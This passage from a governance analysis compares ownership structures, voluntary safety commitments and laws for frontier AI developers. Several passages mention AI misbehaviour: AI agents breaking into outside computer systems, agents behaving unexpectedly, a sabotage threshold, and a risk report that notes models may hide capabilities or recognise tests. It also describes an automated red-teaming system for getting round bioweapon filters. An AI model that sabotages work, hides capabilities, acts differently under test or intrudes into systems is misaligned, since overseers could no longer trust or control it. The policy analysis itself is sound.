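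EPFL professors Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut lead the Apertus project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. The project is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, and Jaggi sits on the initiative's steering committee, according to hpc-ch's *Apertus*. Swiss citizens elect the parliament that funds the universities, and the universities employ the researchers, but citizens do not vote on what the model should do. Apertus's decision-making therefore looks rather like that of a trust of experts, except that the experts work for public institutions.

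Apertus's Apache 2.0 licence gives the public an irrevocable right to copy and change the model, including for commercial use. A future leadership could keep later versions secret but could not take back those already published, so the licence binds the project more firmly than a promise of openness would. For the same reason, nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. That risk is smaller for Apertus than for the most capable models, which Schlag says it does not aim to compete with. A public laboratory that did compete with them would have to choose between openness and the ability to withdraw a model.

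### READ-COOP, a cooperative that runs its own AI

Transkribus turns images of historical handwriting into searchable text. EU research grants of €10.6 million paid for its development, and when the money ran out in 2019, the people behind it founded a cooperative, READ-COOP, to keep it going. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025) tell its history in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*. They searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. All but one of them are members of READ-COOP and several have sat on its board, so their favourable account needs checking against its rules and figures.

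The *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE* (2022) open membership to any person, and to any organisation that could use Transkribus, if the board approves. Rejected applicants can appeal to the general meeting of members. Research funders and public authorities that would not use Transkribus can join as investing members. Each share costs €250. An individual has one vote, however many shares they buy. An institution gets one vote for every four shares, up to five votes for 20 shares (€5,000). Investing members can also have up to five votes each, but together they can hold no more than a quarter of all votes.

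READ-COOP therefore departs from one member, one vote, as EU law allows. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (2003), which created this type of cooperative, says that members should have equal control but permits weighted votes that reflect their contributions. A university can outvote an individual historian by five to one, but no member can buy control, because money buys at most five votes.

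READ-COOP's members elect a board of two to five people for terms of up to three years. They can dismiss board members and appoint representatives to sue them. At least 15% of each year's surplus must first go into a legal reserve, until the reserve reaches €30,000. The board may then propose refunds to members, for example in proportion to the business they did with the cooperative. The rest stays in the cooperative. Members do not earn profits, according to the Transkribus membership page, and those who leave get back at most what they paid for their shares.

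The protection is weaker if the cooperative closes. Under EU rules, its remaining assets should in principle go to a cooperative with similar aims or to another public-interest purpose. But READ-COOP's statutes also let the members divide the surplus among themselves, so it has no complete asset lock. Amending the statutes, dissolving the cooperative or changing its legal form takes three-quarters of the votes cast, at a meeting where members holding half of all votes are present. If too few attend, a second meeting can decide with any number. At the 2025 annual meeting, members holding 40.6% of the votes were present or represented. If turnout were the same at a second meeting, about 30% of all votes would be enough to close the cooperative. Members would be more tempted to do so as its assets grew in value.

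Most people who use Transkribus have no vote in READ-COOP. In October 2024, the cooperative had 227 members and 235,000 registered user accounts, or about one member for every thousand accounts. People can use the service without joining, and an individual who wants a vote pays €250 for a share and €62.50 a year. The core software is also closed, so outsiders cannot copy it. Terras and colleagues argue that publishing it would threaten the income that supports the service. READ-COOP's members can replace its leadership, which Apertus's users cannot do, although anyone can copy Apertus.

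By 2026 the cooperative had more than 250 members and faced a new kind of competition from general-purpose AI models, which were starting to read old handwriting. Its user conference was due to review how the specialised service was positioning itself (Transkribus, 2026). Members can vote on how to respond, but they cannot stop historians from using a rival that reads manuscripts just as well.

### Data cooperatives and nonprofit laboratories

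A data cooperative controls data that AI developers need, but does not build AI itself. Its members pool their data and decide together who may use it and on what terms. Terras and colleagues mention MIDATA, which Swiss researchers set up in 2015 to give people control over their health data, and PescaData, which serves small-scale fishing organisations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The EU's Data Governance Act explicitly covers such cooperatives, though the advocacy group Open Future called it a missed opportunity to develop them properly. A cooperative has much more bargaining power if developers cannot easily find similar data elsewhere, but it has no vote on what they do with the finished model.

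Some nonprofit laboratories build AI. Ai2 has been a nonprofit research institute since 2014. EleutherAI began as a community research group and became a nonprofit foundation in 2023. Terras and colleagues note that both depended on outside resources in late 2024, with Ai2 relying on philanthropy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI.

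A nonprofit laboratory's board, like other nonprofit boards, usually picks its own successors and can change the rules. In the United States, the main outside check is the state attorney general. Nonprofit laboratories are therefore more like steward-owned companies than like READ-COOP, because they remove shareholders without giving the public any more control. A laboratory that needs another grant also has good reason to listen to its donors.

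### Low turnout and slow decisions

Votes give members little control if few of them take part. Only 29% of READ-COOP's members attended or sent a proxy to the 2025 annual meeting, down from 62% in 2020. The number taking part rose from 34 to 75, but membership grew much faster. Terras and colleagues answer that READ-COOP still does far better than most cooperatives, citing earlier research in which at least 95% of members took no part in governance. They also point to monthly online meetings that drew 50 to 75 people throughout 2024.

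The comparison is fair, but the trend is a bad sign for running a service with millions of users this way. Members who skip meetings can still return when something important is at stake, and at READ-COOP those with a tenth of the votes can demand an extraordinary meeting. That threat may restrain a board even in quiet years. But it works only if members notice the problem, which is easier when an archive's transcriptions get worse than when a developer shortens its safety tests without announcing it.

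A cooperative can still act quickly, because its members do not run the business. READ-COOP has to give 30 days' notice of a general meeting, or 15 in urgent cases, but its board can act in between. In early 2024, READ-COOP reduced its workforce slightly after rapid growth, cutting staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. A cooperative AI developer could make urgent safety decisions in the same way, but its members, like shareholders, would often judge those decisions only afterwards.

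Disagreement among members is a harder problem. Terras and colleagues cite research finding that cooperatives have generally succeeded where members have similar interests. Archives and historians all want accurate transcriptions, but the users of a general-purpose chatbot include teachers and students, employers and employees, and people with opposing politics. A single cooperative for all of them might struggle to agree on much besides price.

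### When the government is the owner

Government control of AI raises the fear that politicians will use it for themselves. A minister could press a public developer to soften a model's answers about the government, or to favour projects in marginal constituencies. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for government ownership. Politics can also decide who takes part. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* reports that the EU's project might exclude Switzerland, even though it hosts CERN and is strong in AI research.

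Supporters of public AI want some political influence, since elected control is the point of the proposal, but they need to separate decisions about a model's purpose from interference with its answers. Apertus has two useful protections: universities stand between ministers and the model, and outsiders can inspect the training data for signs of tampering. Harvard's Ash Center calls for political oversight and public participation through democratic processes, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggests citizens' assemblies and public oversight boards. These measures could make it harder for a minister to act alone. However, an assembly that can only give advice does not give the public the binding vote that is essential to the case for public ownership.

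Governments could also buy into the existing companies. US senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and put the shares in a public wealth fund (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*). Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but not at that level, and President Trump has also embraced the general idea. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full nationalisation, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be in the hands of oligarchs.

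A government that owns shares in a company it regulates loses money when it regulates strictly. Suppose a safety regulator delays Lantern's next model and the company's value falls from $10 billion to $9 billion. A government with a 50% stake would lose $500 million. With a 5% stake, which OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government, it would lose $50 million. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, therefore favours small stakes without control. Kalash would put them in a separate public fund with limited voting rights, and use strict institutional barriers to stop politicians from using the fund to influence AI systems or regulatory decisions.

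These safeguards reduce the conflict of interest by removing most of the control that ownership would give the government. A citizen whose government holds non-voting shares might receive better schools or a dividend, but would have no more say over a dangerous model than before. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits. Those benefits may be real, but a passive stake does not address the complaint that private experts decide for everyone else. A voting stake would address it better, but would make it much more important for the regulator to be independent of the government's shareholding. Cavello would build public alternatives instead of buying shares in private AI companies, partly because those companies' economic future is uncertain.

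## The case for voluntary commitments

Changing a company's ownership or setting up a foundation or public laboratory takes years, but a company can promise today to test its models more carefully, whoever owns it. AI developers have made many such promises since 2023. Defenders of this approach think it can achieve much of what a change of ownership is meant to, and far more easily.

### What companies have promised

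In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a set of commitments negotiated with the US government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have testers attack every major public release to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, publish each model's capabilities and limits, and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Other commitments were vaguer, such as using AI to address society's greatest challenges. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already released,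 so they required little of a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further. The 16 original signatories included France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds and later change its approach, as long as it gave its reasons publicly.

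On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

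OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also want a permanent body to set common standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a US organisation should test the most powerful systems before release. He argued that industry should provide most of the money because the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

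The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. As of September, they had not explained what the new body could do to a member that ignored its standards.

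### How one framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and covers only catastrophic risks. It identifies four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. For each one, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
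|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as now | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers |
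| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating or greatly accelerating research, starting with AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and pursue ambitious security projects | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

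Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do, but it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if they don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

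No fixed exam determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the one for automated research shows why. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Test scores alone cannot establish that progress has doubled in speed or that AI caused it.

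Anthropic's staff therefore have to gather evidence and argue from it in a Risk Report published every three to six months. The sabotage analysis in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report also lists ways this analysis could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

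Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers models past the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information.

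Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The directors can therefore change the policy without the consent of the trust, the shareholders or any government.

### The arguments for flexibility

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A company that can revise its rules this quickly can also correct its mistakes, and the policy's change log records several. The original three-month testing cycle made teams run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones. The first version also automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive independently. Anthropic later concluded that this level did not justify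 the safeguards.

If these rules had been in Anthropic's charter, every correction would have needed a shareholder vote, and changing a statute can take even longer. A bad rule can also make a company less safe, because it can keep staff repeating an uninformative test instead of looking for other dangers.

A company that weakens a good rule can also describe the change as a lesson learned, so flexibility is easier to defend for testing methods and schedules than for the basic duty to stop when safeguards fail. A company's charter could require it to publish a framework and accept outside review, while the methods stay in a policy that its board can update.

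Developers can also claim to know most about their own systems. They see a model long before the public does, and Anthropic's reports cover some models that it uses internally and has not released. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, but it still prefers developing best practice with companies to imposing requirements on them. Its view carries weight because it has tested frontier models for three years. But regulators certify aircraft even though the manufacturers know them best, and AI developers' knowledge is likewise a better reason to consult them than to give them the final decision.

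Voluntary frameworks also leave room for experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for discovering flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared its findings with those from the bounties, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. A law could hardly have required a method that nobody had yet built. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Other developers can learn from such an experiment only if the company publishes enough detail for them to check and repeat it.

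Ordinary listed corporations can make promises without changing who owns them. Alphabet's shareholders would probably not accept an asset lock, but Google signed all three pledges. The Seoul commitments brought together companies from the United States, China and the Gulf, which no single country's company law could do. Companies can decline to sign just as easily. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the 2026 White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the two earlier pledges.

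Voluntary commitments can also shape later laws. The signatories of the 2023 commitments intended them to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. GovAI reports that company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Australia now plans to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators can learn a lot from what companies have already tried, but companies may leave out of their frameworks whatever they would find most expensive. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those companies write them. Voluntary commitments can also delay legislation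 if politicians treat them as a substitute, and the Trump administration has repeatedly preferred self-policing to sweeping federal law.

### Why a company might keep its word

A broken promise hurts a company only if somebody finds out. A company deciding whether to break one would therefore weigh the gain against an expected loss of p × L, where p is the chance of discovery and L is the loss that would follow.

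Suppose Lantern, the invented developer from the takeover example, has promised two months of safety testing before each release. Skipping the tests for its next model would earn it an extra $80 million, but being caught would cost it $200 million in lost contracts, staff departures and penalties. If the chance of being caught is 30%, the expected cost of skipping the tests is $60 million, so Lantern would profit by skipping them. At 50%, the expected cost rises to $100 million, and Lantern does better by testing.

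A company loses more by breaking a commitment if its customers learn of the breach, care about it and can buy from someone else. A bank that runs its systems on Lantern's model has good reason to care about leaks and errors, but much less reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the model to build a weapon. Reputation with customers therefore protects AI buyers better than it protects everyone else, and it protects least against the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address.

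Employees are more likely to know whether the company did its tests, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report breaches anonymously and rules out contracts that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Pressure from employees works when enough of them can see the evidence and can afford to leave. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Employees who own shares lose money when a release is late, which may make them more tolerant of shortcuts.

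Rival developers have the skill to spot a breach and a commercial reason to expose it. Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Rivals would be much more likely to discover breaches if they tested each other's models, but they might exaggerate the flaws they found, or overlook them in return for the same favour. They would also need access to valuable secrets.

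Companies can reduce the gain from cheating by making their promises depend on each other. If Lantern's rivals will stop waiting as soon as Lantern does, skipping the tests gives it only a brief lead. Anthropic's policy includes such a promise. Anthropic will match its competitors' protection, and delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a similarly advanced model can show it has contained catastrophic risk. One careless or secretive competitor is enough to stop the promise from taking effect, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition has been met. Such arrangements work best among a few companies that can verify each other's conduct.

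Voluntary commitments may also conflict with competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation.

The law can also punish a company for misleading people about a voluntary commitment. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that the FTC can treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. DiResta writes in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency has become more reluctant to burden AI companies but still pursues deceptive claims about AI products. Baker Botts report that the FTC has also opened an investigation into several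 leading developers.

This threat works best against specific statements that outsiders can check. If Lantern tells customers it tested a model for two months when it did not, its own records can disprove the claim. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguards, a promise Anthropic's policy also contains. Lantern could also avoid the charge of deception by announcing, before the next release, that it will now test for only two weeks. Stricter liability for broken promises would give its lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer promises.

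## The case that only outside law can bind a developer

A company that writes its own promises and designs its own structure can keep the promises vague and leave out constraints that might prove expensive. People who favour legislation expect even well-meaning developers to do both, because developers need capital and face competition.

Developers need capital largely to pay for computing power. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, explains that larger models need so much computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic formed partnerships with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Lévesque reports that Anthropic had raised over $30 billion by September 2025. Anthropic's stock market filing shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. A company that needs this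 much capital cannot ignore what investors want, whatever its charter requires.

In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the leading developers as racing to build something they consider inevitable and extremely powerful. They all say they want to do it properly, but she doubts that the public can rely on this when a competitor is close behind, especially since there is no settled science of building such systems safely.

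Lantern, the invented developer from earlier examples, can show why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose Lantern and one rival each have a new model, and each can either test it for two months or release it at once. Lantern's profit depends on what both companies do:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern tests | $500 million | $400 million |
| Lantern releases at once | $580 million | $480 million |

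Lantern earns $80 million more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. If the rival faces the same figures, both will skip the tests and earn $480 million each, although each would have earned $500 million if both had tested. Suppose a law fines any developer that skips the tests $200 million, and regulators catch half of those that do. The expected fine is $100 million, which is more than the $80 million gained by skipping, so both companies do better by testing.

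Putting stewards in charge of Lantern might not solve the problem. Even if they do not want profit, they may want the company to stay ahead because they think a careful developer should lead the field, and they could skip the tests to keep that lead.

Anthropic's conduct fits this account, since a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

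### Three structures compared

In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque tests whether structure changes behaviour by comparing the conduct of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. If structure had a strong effect, companies with such different legal forms should resolve conflicts between mission and money differently. In Lévesque's account, all three put money first.

The comparison is useful because the companies sell similar products and face similar costs. But three companies are a small sample, and all have stayed at the frontier. A developer whose structure made it turn down capital would probably have fallen behind and so not been included. Lévesque's evidence is therefore stronger on whether a company can protect its mission while staying at the frontier than on whether structure can ever restrain a company.

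The finding is also too sweeping if it means that these companies never accept a disadvantage. OpenAI delayed its latest model in September 2026 and paused its training, which Toner called a good decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But both companies chose how long to delay, and OpenAI acted after reports of its agents behaving unexpectedly, when a release might also have hurt the company.

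Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that competition can make developers more careful as well as less. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. This probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy. A long delay is visible too, but copying it would hurt a rival far more than losing a few candidates.

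Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' missions further, but also to give outsiders new ways to put pressure on the companies. A summary of the report, *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), points to shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. How much either can achieve depends on who can sue and what they can ask the court for.

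### Who can take a developer to court

Only a PBC's shareholders can sue over its public benefit, and the Delaware Code lets them combine their shares to reach the minimum holding. If Lantern were a private PBC worth $10 billion, they would need 2% of its stock, or $200 million worth. Once it listed, they would need only $2 million worth, or 0.02% of its stock, which a well-funded campaign group could buy.

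Winning would be much harder, because courts largely defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director whose fortune depends on an early release can usually vote for it.

Even shareholders who win in court might receive no money from the directors. A Delaware company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless a PBC's charter says otherwise, the law does not treat a failure to balance the interests properly as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. Shareholders can therefore realistically hope only for a court order that stops a decision or makes the directors take it again. An order could still matter if it came before a release, but shareholders would need to learn of the decision in time.

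A nonprofit's purpose usually benefits the public at large, so no particular person has a legal claim to enforce it. The law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. This also protects charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes how they spend their money. Lawfare describes OpenAI's nonprofit status as effectively a deal with California and Delaware to put its mission above profit. In 2024, OpenAI proposed releasing its business from nonprofit control. Opponents who signed the open letter "Not For Private Gain" believed the plan was illegal and, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) recounts, asked the two states' attorneys general to intervene.

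An attorney general has power over a nonprofit but also has many other cases, and can settle for less than the critics want. A settlement may also be changed later. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the Ben & Jerry's study, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if its terms made a stock market listing difficult.

A lawsuit is more likely under a purpose trust than under a nonprofit, because the trust has an enforcer whose job is to bring one. But the enforcer polices the trustees, not the company whose shares they hold. If the trustees vote honestly and the managers ignore them, it is up to the trustees to act. A founder may also choose a friend as enforcer.

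The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive claims even if no shareholder or trustee objects. Securities law lets investors claim damages if they lose money because a listed company misled them. Both depend on a false or misleading statement, so a developer that promises nothing about testing, and then does none, has deceived nobody. Securities damages also go to investors, while the people harmed by an unsafe model may own no shares.

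### How a promise becomes a duty

Legislators can close part of this gap by requiring companies to make the promise and penalising those that break it. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act uses a different method and much larger fines.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
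| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Test their models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the models secure |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | The European Commission |

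SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and to "comply with" it. The second requirement is the important one, because a developer that does not follow its framework breaks the law. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally.

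The developer still writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also advertise a separate framework, and any promise that appears only there remains voluntary. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. He sees this as proof that a developer will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company might also have good reasons to keep two documents, because lawyers would want to remove from the legal one any ambitious goal that could later bring a fine.

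The penalties under SB 53 and EU law differ greatly. If Lantern could gain $80 million by skipping its tests, a $1 million fine would leave it $79 million better off even if California were certain to catch it. Bad publicity or fines for several violations would reduce that gain, but SB 53 works mainly by exposing what companies do. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, could make skipping the tests unprofitable, since it would be almost $1 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

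The EU also relies on a voluntary document, but one backed by law. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, decides in advance which risks it will not accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. Meta refused to sign. A developer could free itself from the Seoul commitments by withdrawing, but one that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies in some other way.

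The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But it could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began. California's law is less than a year old. It is too early to tell whether officials in either jurisdiction will impose serious penalties on a leading developer.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

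Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar transparency laws in New York and Illinois. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that these laws were no longer enough and that governments should regulate AI models more like aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework Anthropic published with his essay. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

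Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access that employees have.
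- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
- Rules would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training goes well beyond SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. That power also covers internal use, where a published model report might come too late. Amodei wants compulsory rules because even if most developers behave safely, a single one that doesn't can put the public at risk. Lantern's figures illustrate this risk.

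Some critics think these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### Repeal, pre-emption and capture

A law binds a developer only while it remains in force, and companies can lobby legislators as well as their own boards. Congress can pre-empt state rules by overriding them with federal law or forbidding states to regulate at all. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports on a Republican attempt in 2025, which later failed, to stop states from regulating AI for a decade. Amodei objected that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

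Pre-emption can also come with real federal duties. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in August 2026, would turn much of the state framework into federal law and add an emergency power to shut models down. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would give enforcement to a single official at the Commerce Department. If that official had no interest in enforcing the law, the states could not step in.

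The companies most affected also help write the rules. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Under the bill, he says, the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and persuaded one federal court that the danger was imminent and nothing milder would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

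Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear a hostile administration would abuse a broader power, but suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases too. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei says that a federal law should primarily set a minimum that states are free to exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. The difference between the bill and the essay is a good reason to judge a developer's support for regulation by the bills it drafts.

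The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the opposite complaint, that strict rules would benefit Anthropic by imposing costs only established companies could afford. Anthropic's June framework would exempt start-ups that earn and spend less than its thresholds, which answers much of this complaint. The objection is stronger for companies just above the thresholds, which would face the same fixed costs as much larger rivals. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* focuses more on the risk that the leading developers will become indispensable to defining the dangers, which an exemption for small companies does not address.

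Legislation is also slow and uncertain. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the new Democratic Congress will try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration will veto whatever it passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. In September, Amodei argued that because legislation was likely to be delayed, companies should set shared standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

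### What a law still needs from the company

To judge a risk report well, a regulator must know roughly what the company knows. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules on these grounds. The proposal lists duties, but the most important ones, including tests for severe risks, depend on steps it leaves out. If a government demands such tests before anyone can perform them reliably, it will get paperwork without reliable evidence about the risks.

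Mowshowitz doubts that any law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Evaluators inside the company could check more, but he reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given theirs less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. A statute could set out who must be given access and punish companies that refuse. It would be less effective against managers who formally cooperate but keep awkward results out of the files.

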